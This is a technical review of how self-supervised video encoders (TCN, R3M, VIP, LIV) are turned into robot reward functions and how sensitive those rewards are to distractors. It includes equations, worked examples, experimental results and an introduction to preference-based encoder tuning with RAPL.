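# Distractor sensitivity of self-supervised video encoders used as robot reward functions

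## How a video encoder becomes a robot reward

A robot reward function is a rule that scores a robot's behaviour so that a learning algorithm can make high-scoring behaviour more common. Many research groups now derive this rule from video instead of writing it by hand. They take a neural network already trained on a large collection of videos, many of them showing people doing household tasks, and use it to measure how closely the robot's camera image resembles an image of the finished task. The closer the resemblance, the higher the score. The resemblance can increase because the task has progressed, but also because a cloud has crossed the sun and changed the lighting. Researchers call such irrelevant changes distractors, and they disagree about how badly distractors distort video-based rewards and what to do about it.

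The learning algorithm is a form of reinforcement learning. *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video* (McCarthy, Tan and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account. An agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy maps observations to actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of future rewards, usually giving later rewards slightly less weight. In the basic setup, only the reward defines the task, so an error in the reward changes what the robot is trained to do.

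In a simulator, a programmer can write a reward for closing a drawer in a line or two, because the software tracks the drawer's exact position. *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) points out that this measurement isn't available in a real kitchen. One alternative is a sparse reward, which the robot receives only when it succeeds. But an untrained robot rarely succeeds by chance. In the paper's simulated kitchen tasks, a robot trained with a sparse reward solved none of them, even with the simulator's exact state as its input. A dense reward guides the robot by scoring every step. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes hand-made dense rewards as costly, brittle and specific to one task.

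### From picture to number

An encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses embeddings of 32 numbers in its main experiments. Training determines which images get similar embeddings. The encoders in dispute (TCN, R3M, VIP and LIV) learned mainly from the order or spacing of video frames. The footage itself provides that signal, so the literature calls these encoders self-supervised, although R3M and LIV also use text descriptions.

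Ma and colleagues turn an encoder into a reward as follows. Let φ be the encoder, o the current image and g a goal image, meaning a photograph of the finished task. The similarity of the current image to the goal is the straight-line distance between the two embeddings, with a minus sign:

S(o; g) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖

The reward for moving from image o to the next image o′ is the gain in similarity:

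R(o, o′; g) = S(o′; g) − S(o; g)

This is the goal-distance reward. The user supplies a photograph and nothing else, though McCarthy and colleagues count even that requirement as a limitation.

Suppose an encoder had just two outputs, one for how far a drawer is open and one for how dark the table looks, with the goal image at (0, 0). The robot starts at (4, 3), a distance of 5 from the goal, and its reward is the decrease in that distance. If it pushes the drawer halfway shut, the embedding moves to (2, 3), the distance falls to 3.61 and the robot receives a reward of 1.39. If it instead does nothing while a shadow leaves the table, the embedding moves to (4, 0), the distance falls to 4 and the robot receives a reward of 1 for standing still. If it closes the drawer a quarter of the way while the shadow deepens from 3 to 5, the embedding moves to (3, 5) and the reward is −0.83, a penalty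 for useful work. In real embeddings, a shadow and a drawer may each shift many of the numbers at once, which makes the irrelevant part harder to find and remove.

Under this formula, if later rewards are not discounted, the rewards over a whole attempt add up to the similarity of the last image minus the similarity of the first. The intermediate terms cancel, so the total does not depend on the images in between.

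*Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, still proposes distance-to-goal scoring. It suggests scoring a robot's final image by its distance from the end images of successful demonstrations, using the visual encoder already inside the robot's control network. It reports no policy trained this way. The paper defers scoring every step because similarity to the final state usually does not rise steadily during a valid attempt. For example, a robot may have to move its arm away from its position in the goal image to fetch an object it needs.

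### What counts as a distractor

A distractor is anything visible in the scene that has no bearing on whether, or how well, the robot does the task. Typical distractors are a moving shadow, a nudged camera, an extra object on the table, or the colour of a block when colour is irrelevant to the task. Distractor sensitivity is how much the reward changes when distractors change but the state of the task does not.

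Xu and colleagues apply this definition in their training data by editing frames from successful robot videos. The edits add irrelevant objects, change the background, recolour objects the robot doesn't need to touch, or hide part of the scene. Each edited frame keeps the progress value of the original, so the correct reward for moving between the two is zero.

*Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the reward for expert videos changes when the camera angle or lighting changes but the robot's actions stay the same. Under heavy lighting changes in simulation, the reward changed by 49.7% for VIPER, which is built on video prediction, by 30.1% for ReWiND, which estimates progress, and by 19.4% for the paper's own method. None of these methods rewards closeness to a goal as measured by an encoder trained on how video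 frames relate in time, so the figures are only weak evidence about VIP or R3M. They do suggest that the problem is hard to eliminate, since the reward still changed by about a fifth under a method designed to suppress irrelevant variation.

What counts as a distractor depends on the task and the person who wants it done. In one of Tian and colleagues' simulated tasks, the arm has to push rectangular blocks together regardless of colour, so colour is the distractor. But their paper opens with a user who may want plates stacked by colour. An encoder that had learned to ignore colour, which helps with the blocks, would do badly with the plates.

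### Two failures that resemble it

Distractor sensitivity is easy to confuse with two other problems that can occur in the same setting, such as a kitchen. In arm fixation, the reward follows the position or motion of the robot's arm instead of the arm's effect on the objects. In a missed preference, the reward doesn't account for how someone wants the task done.

A robot has to move cups from a counter to a drying rack. Its owner wants it to keep away from the espresso machine, a preference taken from Tian and colleagues' opening example. The goal photograph, taken in the morning, shows the cups in the rack with the arm resting above them.

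In the afternoon the sun comes round and the counter brightens. No cup has moved, but the score has. That is distractor sensitivity.

On another attempt, the robot moves its empty gripper to the spot above the rack and stops. The camera image now matches the goal photograph in one large, obvious feature, the gripper's position, so the score rises even though the cups are still on the counter. This is arm fixation. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (Verghese and Atkeson, 2026) reports a very similar failure on a physical robot. The robot had to fold a cloth corner to corner, and the goal image showed the gripper above the two stacked corners. In one run with VIP's reward, the robot learned to skip the first corner, go straight to the opposite one and stay there.

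On a third attempt, the robot carries every cup to the rack but swings each one over the espresso machine. The final image matches the photograph, so the robot receives the full reward. The owner is unhappy because the reward doesn't account for their preference that cups not pass over the machine.

These problems need different fixes. A shadow comes and goes regardless of what the robot does, so it mostly adds noise to the learning. The arm is the easiest thing in the image for the robot to change, and its position correlates with progress in successful videos, so the reward may easily track the arm instead of the cups. A missed preference comes from too little sensitivity. An encoder could ignore every shadow and still produce full reward for a route over the espresso machine, because the total goal-distance reward depends only on the first and last images. Conversely, a reward that captured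 the owner's wishes about the route might still jump when the sun came out.

### Rank correlation and success rate

Researchers mostly check a learned reward in two ways. Rank correlation compares it with a ground-truth reward, which they compute from the simulator's exact state. The usual version is Spearman's. Replace each signal's values over n frames with their ranks, let d be the difference between a frame's two ranks, and, if there are no ties,

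ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A value of 1 means the two signals rank the frames in the same order, and −1 means they rank them in opposite orders. If the true ranks of four frames are 1, 2, 3, 4 and the learned reward ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, then Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8. Tian and colleagues average ρ over 100 videos.

The figure is only as informative as the signal the reward is compared with. Tian and colleagues use a ground-truth reward that includes the user's preference. Xu and colleagues correlate predicted progress with the ground-truth order of each trajectory, which tests whether the reward tracks progress but not whether it reflects preferences about how the task is done. The value can also be high despite the other two failures. In a successful video, the arm reaches its final position at about the same time as the cups, so a reward that followed only the arm could still rank the frames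 well. If the camera is nudged before the video begins, every distance might increase by a similar amount, leaving the ranks unchanged.

Success rate is the share of test attempts in which a policy trained on the reward completes the task. It is closer to what people want from a robot, but definitions vary. Tian and colleagues count an attempt only if the robot finishes with a high ground-truth reward, so an attempt that ignores the preference can count as a failure. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, count a drawer task as complete once the robot has opened the correct drawer by 54 millimetres. Success rate also depends on the learning algorithm, the amount of practice and how well the policy interprets images. To isolate the reward's effect, Tian and colleagues give every policy the simulator's exact state as input and vary only the reward.

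### Why the reward is a bad place for a distractor

Distractors can also impair a policy directly. *Ego Guidance* (2026) reports that a robot control network called π0.5 completed a cucumber-moving task in 9 of 10 trials on the normal table, but in only 4 of 10 after the experimenters added static objects. The added objects only disrupted the policy, and nothing in the test rewarded it for seeking them out.

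A distractor in the reward does harm during training because training favors whatever raises the score. Li and colleagues write that errors in the reward representation "directly become optimization targets". Luo and colleagues observed this when they trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of several, using Robometer, a learned model that scores robot videos against a written instruction. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures from opening the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. When they trained on the simulator's own completion signal instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by a statistically negligible 1.6.

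Luo and colleagues explain that training makes an outcome more frequent whenever it scores higher than the attempts it can replace. Most failed attempts in the drawer task achieve very little and score low, while opening the wrong drawer looks like progress and scores well above them. Training therefore replaces low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer openings, even if the reward does not prefer the wrong drawer to the right one. The success rate also rose, so tracking it alone would have hidden the increase in wrong-drawer openings. Luo and colleagues then used this rule to predict which of three layouts of a cube-stacking task would go wrong. Training raised the share of wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that layout and did not raise it in the other two.

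Goal-distance rewards come under the same pressure as Robometer, which is a different kind of reward. Ma and colleagues gave a motion planner more and more candidate movements to choose from. With VIP's reward, the planner's success rate climbed to 44%. With rewards from the other encoders they tested this way, including R3M, it often fell, and they conclude that the stronger search was exploiting peaks in the reward unrelated to the task. Training a policy also means that the reward has to score situations unlike any in its own training data. According to *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), distractor features lead to a much larger gap between the behaviour a reward model learned from and the behaviour of the policy later trained on it.

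### Three proposed answers

Ma and colleagues argue that frame order is enough to teach an encoder a general notion of progress. They think an encoder that learns how many steps separate an image from the goal, across enough varied human video, can apply that notion to robots it has never seen. Tian and colleagues think this bypasses the people the robot works for, and that someone has to rank videos of the robot before the encoder can separate what matters from what merely tends to accompany it. Others narrow what the reward can respond to. Li and colleagues compute it from a part of the representation that they train to carry only task-relevant change. Verghese and Atkeson compute it from the motion of points on the relevant objects, so a robot gets no reward for pulling at a microwave door it has failed to grip. They call this modelling human preferences, but they collect no rankings,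 and the "preferences" are predictions, learned from human video, of how the objects will move next. Narrowing the reward to the cups should help with the sunlight and the idle gripper, but it would not, on its own, convey that the owner wants the espresso machine left alone.

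## The case for learning rewards from the order of video frames

A video of someone washing dishes usually begins with dirty plates and ends with clean ones. Later frames therefore tend to show more of the job done, and the video already records the order of its frames. Researchers who train encoders on frame order argue that it gives a robot a measure of progress without anyone having to define progress, label it or install a sensor for it.

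The argument is stronger because robot data is hard to collect. McCarthy and colleagues describe a circular problem in which robots are too limited to gather useful experience on their own, and remain limited without it. Paying people to steer robots is expensive, and simulators get some of the physics wrong. Internet video already shows an enormous variety of household chores. It doesn't record forces or the commands a robot would need to reproduce a movement, but this matters much less for learning a reward from video than for learning a policy, because a reward only has to score images.

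The Ego4D collection of first-person video shows how many ordered pairs of frames video can supply. Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *R3M*, describe it as more than 3,500 hours of people cooking, socialising and assembling things in over 70 locations, with a text description of each clip. Ma and colleagues trained VIP on a subset of about 72,000 short clips and 4.3 million frames. An average clip in the subset has about 60 frames, which makes 1,770 pairs whose order is known, or more than 120 million pairs across all the clips. A person judging one pair a second without a break would need about four years to label that many.

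In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that labels based on frame order scale very well but assume that progress keeps pace with time. But people also pause, hunt for a lid, or put something down and pick it up again. Supporters can reply that such detours average out over enough video, leaving what tasks have in common as they approach completion.

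Most of the evidence here comes from four encoders: TCN, R3M, VIP and LIV. Only VIP fits the common description of them as self-supervised encoders trained on large first-person video datasets. R3M and LIV were also trained on text, and TCN learned from about an hour of footage of a single activity. Because of these differences, evidence for one encoder often doesn't apply to the others.

### TCN: two cameras and one demonstration

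Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, filmed people pouring drinks with two phones at once, one showing the pourer's own view and the other moving freely around the scene. Their training method takes three frames at a time. An "anchor" frame comes from one phone. A "positive" frame comes from the other phone at the same instant, so it may look quite different while showing the same stage of the pour. A "negative" frame comes from the same recording slightly earlier or later, so it looks much like the anchor but shows a different stage. With f as the encoder, and a, p and n marking the anchor, positive and negative, the training enforces

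‖f(xᵃ) − f(xᵖ)‖² + α < ‖f(xᵃ) − f(xⁿ)‖²

where α is a safety margin, set to 0.2. If the two simultaneous views lie at a squared distance of 0.5, the neighbouring moment has to lie beyond 0.7.

The two phones' views differ in angle, distance, blur and background, so the encoder has to discount those differences to bring the anchor and the positive together. The anchor and the negative differ in little besides when they were filmed, so the encoder also has to register what changed between them, such as the level of liquid or the tilt of the container. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that the method teaches the encoder to ignore viewpoint, lighting and background. Of the four losses, only this one directly penalises an encoder for reacting to a class of irrelevant differences. The penalty applies only to differences between the two views, so it doesn't cover a shadow that crosses the table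 and appears in both.

A single-camera version takes the positive frame from within 0.2 seconds of the anchor and the negative frame from more than 0.4 seconds away. It needs only ordinary video, but it no longer pushes the encoder to ignore viewpoint and background. The later encoders build on this version because internet video rarely shows the same moment from two angles.

For the robot experiment, Sermanet and colleagues used about 20 minutes of video of people pouring, 20 minutes of people handling cups and bottles in other ways, and 20 minutes of robot arms doing similar things. They started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so the method still relied on some human labelling. They trained a separate encoder for each task, each with an output of 32 numbers.

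The TCN reward also differs from the goal-distance reward. It compares each frame of the robot's attempt with the frame at the same point in one human demonstration. With v and w as the embeddings of the demonstration frame and the robot's frame,

R = −α‖w − v‖² − β√(γ + ‖w − v‖²)

Here α and β are weights and γ is a small constant. The squared term dominates when the robot is far from the demonstration, and the square-root term keeps the reward sensitive to small differences when it is close. Because every frame contributes to the reward, it can reflect how the robot does the task as well as how it ends up, provided the encoder captures the relevant difference. However, the robot has to keep to the demonstrator's timing.

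In the main test, a physical robot arm had to pour beads into a cup, given a single video of a person pouring liquid. The researchers weighed the beads in the cup after each attempt. With the two-camera encoder, the arm poured consistently after 10 rounds of 10 attempts, and learning from a different demonstration took 20 rounds. The arm failed to learn the task with the single-camera encoder, even though both encoders were trained on the same recordings. It also failed with plain ImageNet features and with an earlier method called "shuffle and learn".

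A test without the robot supports the same conclusion. Sermanet and colleagues used each encoder to match every frame of one pouring video to the frame at the same stage of another. The average misalignment was 18.8% with two cameras, 25.8% with one, 29.8% with ImageNet features and 28.1% for frames picked at random. In this experiment, time order alone did little better than chance, and most of the improvement over chance came from adding the second camera. This weakens the case for citing TCN in support of learning from ordinary video.

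The evidence on distractors is weaker than the claims. Sermanet and colleagues show pictures in which the encoder matches hand positions and liquid levels across different backgrounds and people. In a separate experiment on copying human poses, they tested three camera angles absent from training and moved the camera closer. The error rose but stayed below that of a model trained only on human-supplied labels, and they call the encoder "somewhat robust" to viewpoint. However, that encoder was also trained on some human-labelled poses, and the experiment measured error in the robot's joint angles, not changes in reward. They did not test how much the reward changes when only the lighting or the background changes.

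### R3M: frame order plus text

R3M applies the single-camera idea to Ego4D. Nair and colleagues wanted a general-purpose encoder that other teams could use without retraining, so they combined time contrast, text and a penalty that favours compact embeddings.

For time contrast, the training draws three frames i, j and k from a clip, in that order, and a frame from another video. Writing S for minus the distance between two embeddings, the loss for one clip is

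−log [ e^S(i,j) / ( e^S(i,j) + e^S(i,k) + e^S(i,other) ) ]

The loss falls as the nearer frame j moves closer to i and the other two move away. Suppose the distances from i are 1 to frame j, 2 to frame k and 4 to the frame from the other video. The fraction is about 0.71 and the loss 0.35. If training moves frame k to a distance of 3, the fraction rises to 0.84 and the loss drops to 0.17. The loss constrains distances between frames near and far in time, but it has no term for a goal or the end of a task.

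The text ingredient is a second network that takes the embeddings of the clip's first frame and a later frame, along with the clip's description, such as "putting the apple on the plate". It scores how much of the described action is completed between the two frames. Training raises the score for later frames over earlier ones and for matching descriptions over mismatched ones. R3M therefore uses frame order in both the distances and this score. The compactness penalty adds the size of the embedding to the loss, with a weight of 0.00001, compared with 1 for each of the other two ingredients.

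Nair and colleagues tested R3M only as a vision system for robots, freezing the encoder and training small policies on its output to copy demonstrations. Across 12 simulated tasks, the policies succeeded about 62% of the time, more than 10 percentage points better than with the best earlier encoder. In a graduate student's apartment, they also gave a robot arm 20 demonstrations of each of five chores, such as putting lettuce in a pan. The arm succeeded in 56% of trials with R3M and 24% with CLIP, an encoder trained to match photographs with captions.

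Removing only the compactness penalty from R3M lowered simulated success from 62.4% to 59.4%, while removing only the text lowered it to 53.2%. The text-free version is the only self-supervised one, and it still beat the earlier encoders, but "R3M" usually refers to the version trained on written descriptions.

None of this tests R3M as a reward, which Nair and colleagues list as future work. Other researchers later tried using either the distance between R3M's embeddings or its text score as the reward. Nair and colleagues never claimed that R3M would work this way, so poor results with either method count only against using it as a reward.

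They write that a good representation should leave out irrelevant features such as backgrounds, and they hoped that using text and keeping the representation compact would achieve this. The apartment was cluttered, so the policies coped with some irrelevant detail. But the demonstrations came from the same rooms as the trials, and the experiment never changed the clutter alone.

### VIP: distance as time remaining

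Ma and colleagues designed VIP as a reward from the outset. They treat a person in a video as an agent pursuing the goal shown in the last frame. Video doesn't record the actions that lead to the goal, so they use the dual, a standard device from optimisation theory, to replace the search for the best policy with a search for a value function. This function measures how good it is to be in the situation shown in one image when another image shows the goal.

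Let o₁ be the first frame of a clip, g the last, and o and o′ two neighbouring frames in between. Let r be the reward the imagined agent receives, V the value function and γ a discount of 0.98 per step. The dual problem is

max over φ, min over V: E[ (1 − γ)V(o₁; g) + log E[exp( r(o, g) + γV(o′; g) − V(o; g) )] ]

where E is an average over the videos. No action appears anywhere. The next frame stands in for the result of whatever the person did, which is valid if the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

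Ma and colleagues set the reward r to −1 for every frame before the goal and 0 at the goal. The value of a frame is then minus the number of steps remaining, with distant steps counting less. A frame 10 steps from the end has a value of about −9.1, a frame 50 steps away has about −31.8, and no value can fall below −50.

Their last move is to drop the separate value function and let distance in the embedding play its part. If d(o) is the distance from frame o to the goal frame, the value of o is −d(o), and the loss that trains the encoder becomes

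L(φ) = (1 − γ)·E[d(o₁)] + log E[exp( 1 + γd(o′) − d(o) )]

The VIP paper prints the final loss with the signs of the two distances in the exponent swapped, which would favour encoders that put earlier frames nearer the goal. The paper's derivation, the accompanying code and the restatement in the later LIV paper all match the version above.

The first term pulls the first frame of a clip towards the last. Ordinary time contrast does the reverse and separates frames that are far apart in time. Ma and colleagues want the beginning and end of a task to be linked because the link encodes that one leads to the other.

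The second term compares neighbouring frames. If distance equals the discounted number of steps left, then d(o) = 1 + γd(o′) and the exponent is zero. If the distance doesn't fall enough from one frame to the next, the exponent is positive and the penalty grows quickly. A pair with an exponent of 3 weighs about 20 times as much as a pair at zero. A few such pairs can therefore dominate the loss, which pushes the encoder towards distances that fall smoothly.

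Applying the one-step rule repeatedly separates the early frames from the goal, even though nothing in this loss explicitly pushes them away. The goal is at distance 0, so the frame before it should be at 1, the frame before that at 1 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.98, the next at 2.94, and so on back to the start. Ma and colleagues call this effect implicit time contrast. They prove that the distances fall at every step along a perfect path if an embedding distance can represent the true value exactly and actions have predictable results.

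Real videos satisfy these conditions only roughly. People don't take perfect paths, and an ordinary distance is the same in both directions, while pouring water out of a glass is much easier than getting it back in. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this asymmetry and report that it did no visible harm. The rule also requires only that the embedding change steadily over a clip, so anything in view that changes steadily can help satisfy it.

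### What VIP's reward achieved

The simulated tests used 12 kitchen tasks, each seen from three cameras, with three repetitions. In an easy setting the arm started near the right object, and in a hard setting it started above the stove whatever the task. At each step a standard planner proposed 32 movements, ran each one in the simulator and scored it by how close its last image came to the goal image. With VIP's reward the planner solved about 30% of the tasks. VIP was the only encoder that made substantial progress in the hard setting.

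The paper's best evidence is its comparison using a stronger planner, in which VIP's success rate rose to 44% while the rates for R3M and an ImageNet-trained network often fell. Ma and colleagues call the decline reward hacking. Their design supports this explanation because the planner tried each candidate movement in the simulator itself, which rules out errors in predicting a movement's effects.

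They also measured how far the arm and the objects ended up from their positions in the goal image. Planning with VIP reduced both errors fairly reliably. With several other encoders, the arm moved away from its goal position on average, so those rewards did not properly track even the arm.

VIP and R3M share a network design, a set of clips and most training settings. When Ma and colleagues used the encoders only to process images for imitating demonstrations, R3M did slightly better, with 55.9% success against 53.6%, so VIP's advantage as a reward doesn't come from better vision in general. They also trained an encoder with a simpler loss that keeps a one-step rule but drops the term that pulls the first and last frames together. This encoder beat all the earlier ones in the easy setting but fell well behind VIP in the hard one, as one would expect if that term helps the reward work over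 long stretches of a task.

A policy that learned by trial and error, using VIP as both its visual encoder and its reward function, succeeded in 40% of test attempts overall.

Ma and colleagues also tested the reward on a real robot. For each of four table-top tasks, they recorded about 20 demonstrations (for the drawer task, 10 demonstrations and 20 failures), and the robot learned from these recordings without any practice. One policy copied every recorded step equally, while the other gave more weight to steps with a high reward. Each percentage below comes from 10 trials.

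| Task | VIP, equal weights | VIP, reward weights | R3M, equal weights | R3M, reward weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 50 | 100 | 10 | 80 |
| Push a bottle | 50 | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| Place a toy melon | 10 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Fold a towel | 20 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

Each encoder also processed the policy's visual input, so its reward is best judged by comparing the two columns for that encoder. VIP's reward helped on all four tasks. R3M's reward helped on the two pushing tasks, and on the drawer it helped more than VIP's did. On the melon and the towel, R3M's policy never succeeded with equal weights, so there was little for its reward to improve. Ten trials are too few to distinguish 90% from 70%, but the gap between 90% and zero on the towel is unlikely to be chance. A VIP encoder trained only on the robot's own recordings failed every time, which supports the claim that the large collection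 of human video was necessary.

However, reweighting demonstrations is an easy test of a reward, because the robot only copies what someone showed it and has little opportunity to find a bad movement that scores well. A robot that practises for itself can find one, as Verghese and Atkeson's robot did in the run where it learned to hover over the far corner of a cloth.

### Smoothness and correlation

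Ma and colleagues attribute VIP's success to smoothness. In a good demonstration, the distance to the goal image should fall at each step. They counted "bumps", the steps where the distance rises and the reward turns negative. In their robot recordings, 24.3% of steps were bumps with VIP, 32.3% with R3M, 36.6% with the ImageNet network and 43.8% with CLIP. VIP also had the fewest bumps on Ego4D and far fewer extreme rewards in either direction than R3M.

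VIP gave the smoothest rewards, but it still penalised about a quarter of the steps in a recording. Some of those steps may have been real detours, but the figure doesn't distinguish detours from changes in lighting or a hand passing in front of the camera. A reward that followed only the arm could also score well on smoothness, as it could on rank correlation.

Ma and colleagues also compared the learned rewards with the reward engineers had written by hand for the simulated kitchen. On 8 of the 12 tasks, VIP's reward correlated highly with the hand-written one for at least one of the three camera views, with R² as high as 0.95. R3M's correlation was much weaker. They suggest that VIP might eventually replace hand-written rewards.

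That interpretation reads too much into the result. "At least one camera" is a generous criterion, and on the other four tasks no camera met it. Each encoder's reward was also compared with the engineers' reward on movements produced by that encoder's own planner, so VIP and R3M were evaluated on different images. The engineers' reward includes credit for bringing the arm near its goal position and near the object, as well as for moving the object, so an encoder could agree with it closely and still show arm fixation.

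The VIP experiments don't directly test sensitivity to distractors. The three cameras vary the viewpoint between tasks, but the camera doesn't move between the current image and the goal image. In simulation, the goal image is the last frame of a demonstration filmed in the same kitchen from the same camera, so the two images differ little in ways unrelated to the task. On the real robot, Ma and colleagues averaged the goal embedding over the final frames of all the demonstrations, which probably reduces the effect of incidental details in any one image. They list as a limitation that they tried only goal images from the robot's own surroundings. They showed that, in a stable scene, VIP's reward is harder for a planner to exploit than those of competing methods.

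### LIV: goals in words

A goal-distance reward needs a photograph of the finished task. *LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up to VIP by some of the same team, lets the user write "open the microwave" instead. It adds a second encoder that maps sentences into the same embedding space as the images. The reward is still the gain in similarity, with the sentence in place of the goal image. Similarity is now the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, multiplied by 50 to span the range of values that VIP's step-counting requires.

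The core of the loss has two parts. One is VIP's loss on image goals, which orders the frames of a clip. The other, the loss that trained CLIP, draws the clip's last frame and its description together while pushing the description away from the last frames of other clips. Ma and colleagues prove that VIP's loss with a written goal reduces to CLIP's loss plus a constant when the "video" is one frame repeated. They also included VIP's loss with written goals in the main training because preliminary runs suggested that it helped.

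Ma and colleagues started LIV from CLIP's trained weights and continued training on EPIC-KITCHENS, a collection of first-person kitchen video with 90,000 annotated segments, 20 million frames and about 20,000 distinct descriptions. LIV therefore learned from CLIP's captioned photographs as well as from the descriptions of the kitchen clips.

| Encoder | Video | Supervision besides time | What the reward compares |
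|---|---|---|---|
| TCN | About an hour of pouring and related handling | A second camera; ImageNet start | Each frame with the matching frame of a demonstration |
| R3M | Ego4D subset | Text descriptions | None proposed by its makers |
| VIP | Ego4D subset | None | Current image with a goal image |
| LIV | EPIC-KITCHENS | Text descriptions; CLIP start | Current image with a goal image or sentence |

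LIV was a weak reward for written goals when used directly after its training on human video. A planner using it solved 1.3% of attempts in the simulated kitchen and 29.7% in MetaWorld, a simulated table-top with a drawer, a tap and two mugs. After further training on recordings from the same simulators, its success rates rose to 20.0% and 55.2%, the best in both settings. R3M's text score reached 16.1% and 43.9% after further training on the same recordings. For written goals, these results mostly support the claim that human video is a good starting point for further training, rather than the stronger claim that it yields a reward that works on unseen robots without adjustment.

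Without any adjustment, a planner using R3M's text score solved 8.8% of attempts in the kitchen, well ahead of LIV. But when Ma and colleagues reran the test with randomly chosen instructions, it did no worse, solving 12.1%. They trace this to R3M's training, which gives higher scores to frames further from the start of a clip. Frames further apart in time usually look more different, so the score had come to measure how much the picture had changed. In that kitchen, a planner that maximizes change in the picture will sometimes open the right door.

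This is the clearest example in the four papers of an encoder learning the wrong thing from frame order. The researchers changed the instruction and left the scene alone, so the test shows that the score doesn't depend on the task, but it doesn't measure how strongly the score reacts to a shadow. The test covers R3M's text score but not its embedding distances. Training on the simulator's own recordings removed the fault. Adjusted R3M scored 16.1% with the right instruction and zero with a random one, while adjusted LIV scored 20.0% and zero. Unadjusted LIV scored too low to judge, at 1.3% and 1.0%.

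Ma and colleagues also repeated the stronger-planner test in MetaWorld. The success rate of unadjusted LIV rose from 29.7% to 34%, while CLIP's fell from 18.2% to 14.7%. They list R3M among the rewards that the stronger planner exploited, but its success rate went from 18.3% to 18.1%, which is effectively no change given the spread between runs. On these figures, the reward hacking seen with VIP's rivals in the kitchen recurs for CLIP but not for R3M.

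The LIV paper has no controlled distractor test either. Ma and colleagues show curves in which the distance to the goal falls over videos of robots that LIV had never seen. In one video, a robot puts a hat on a bottle, and the distance rises for a while in the middle. They point out that the robot is lifting the hat needlessly high at that moment, and take the rise as a sign that LIV detects inefficient movement. That may be right, but a hat held high also makes the image look less like the goal for reasons unrelated to efficiency. They also show several robot videos on which the reward for a written goal fails to follow progress. They name unfamiliar camera angles, which are irrelevant to the task, as one likely cause, but they don't measure the size of the effect.

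### What has followed

These results date from 2017 to 2023, and the encoders behind R3M, VIP and LIV are small by current standards. Zhang and colleagues describe a field that has since moved largely to vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce words or numbers. Some of the newer methods need no additional training. GVL prompts an existing model to estimate progress through a video, and TOPReward prompts one to judge whether the task is complete and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the reward. Other methods train a vision-language model specifically to evaluate robots. RoboReward gives scores against a written rubric, VLAC and Robo-Dopamine estimate the change in progress between two images, and Robometer jointly learns progress, success and preferences between attempts.

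Reward models still learn from frame order, although their architecture has changed. Zhang and colleagues report that the most common way to produce progress labels automatically is still to treat later frames of a successful demonstration as closer to completion. Developers now often add examples where that rule would mislead, by reversing clips, cutting them short or pairing them with the wrong instruction. Using wrong instructions directly targets the fault that the random-instruction test exposed in R3M, because a model can't get such examples right by measuring how much the picture has changed.

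The survey also separates kinds of evidence that the early papers tended to combine. Ordering the frames of successful videos correctly shows that a model can track time, but Zhang and colleagues argue that only videos with failures, reversals or pauses can show whether it tracks progress. They also caution that a policy's success depends on more than the reward. They treat stability under distractors, changed backgrounds and moved cameras as a separate property to test.

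## The case for tuning the encoder on human rankings

Someone can carry cups to a drying rack around the espresso machine or over it. Frame order supplies the same labels for videos of both routes, so those labels don't push an encoder to separate them. Tian and colleagues base their case on this gap. They call frame order a proxy task, a training exercise that stands in for what the user wants. In one of their tasks, the user wants a robot to push two objects to a goal area together. Pushing only one object there makes the image look more like the goal image, so a reward based on progress increases.

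In Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), a person ranks videos of a robot, and training adjusts a pretrained encoder until the distances between its embeddings match the rankings.

The other half of their argument is about how to use a limited number of human rankings. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the work, reports that collecting 200 rankings for a single task took about a day. They borrow from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations, the principle that the right reward makes the robot's behaviour indistinguishable from the person's ideal behaviour. The reward can therefore be a fixed formula that measures the mismatch between the robot's video and a good demonstration. The robot still needs features in which to compare the two, so RAPL uses every ranking to learn those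 features and none to learn a reward score.

### From a ranking to an encoder

A person watches three videos and ranks them, with i the best, j the second and k the worst. Because an encoder produces distances, Tian and colleagues convert this ranking of quality into a comparison of similarity. They use i as an anchor and take the ranking to mean that j is more similar to i than k is.

Converting a ranking into similarity judgements works if similarity means closeness in the user's reward. If the anchor, video j and video k have rewards of 10, 7 and 2, j is 3 away from the anchor and k is 8 away. The conversion can fail if similarity means visual similarity. Video k might look the same as the anchor except for one moment when a cup passes over the espresso machine, while j shows a slower route under different lighting. Training still pulls j towards the anchor, because the encoder is supposed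 to discount differences that the user disregards.

To turn distances into probabilities, RAPL uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons published in 1952. If two options have scores s₁ and s₂, the model gives the first a probability of e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂) of winning. RAPL's score for a video is minus its distance d from the anchor:

P(j is closer to i than k is) = e^(−d(i,j)) / ( e^(−d(i,j)) + e^(−d(i,k)) )

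Equal distances give a probability of 0.5. Training looks for the encoder φ that makes the person's rankings as probable as possible:

max over φ: Σ log P(j is closer to i than k is)

The sum is over all the ranked triplets. Both RAPL papers write it without a logarithm but describe it as maximum likelihood estimation, which normally includes one.

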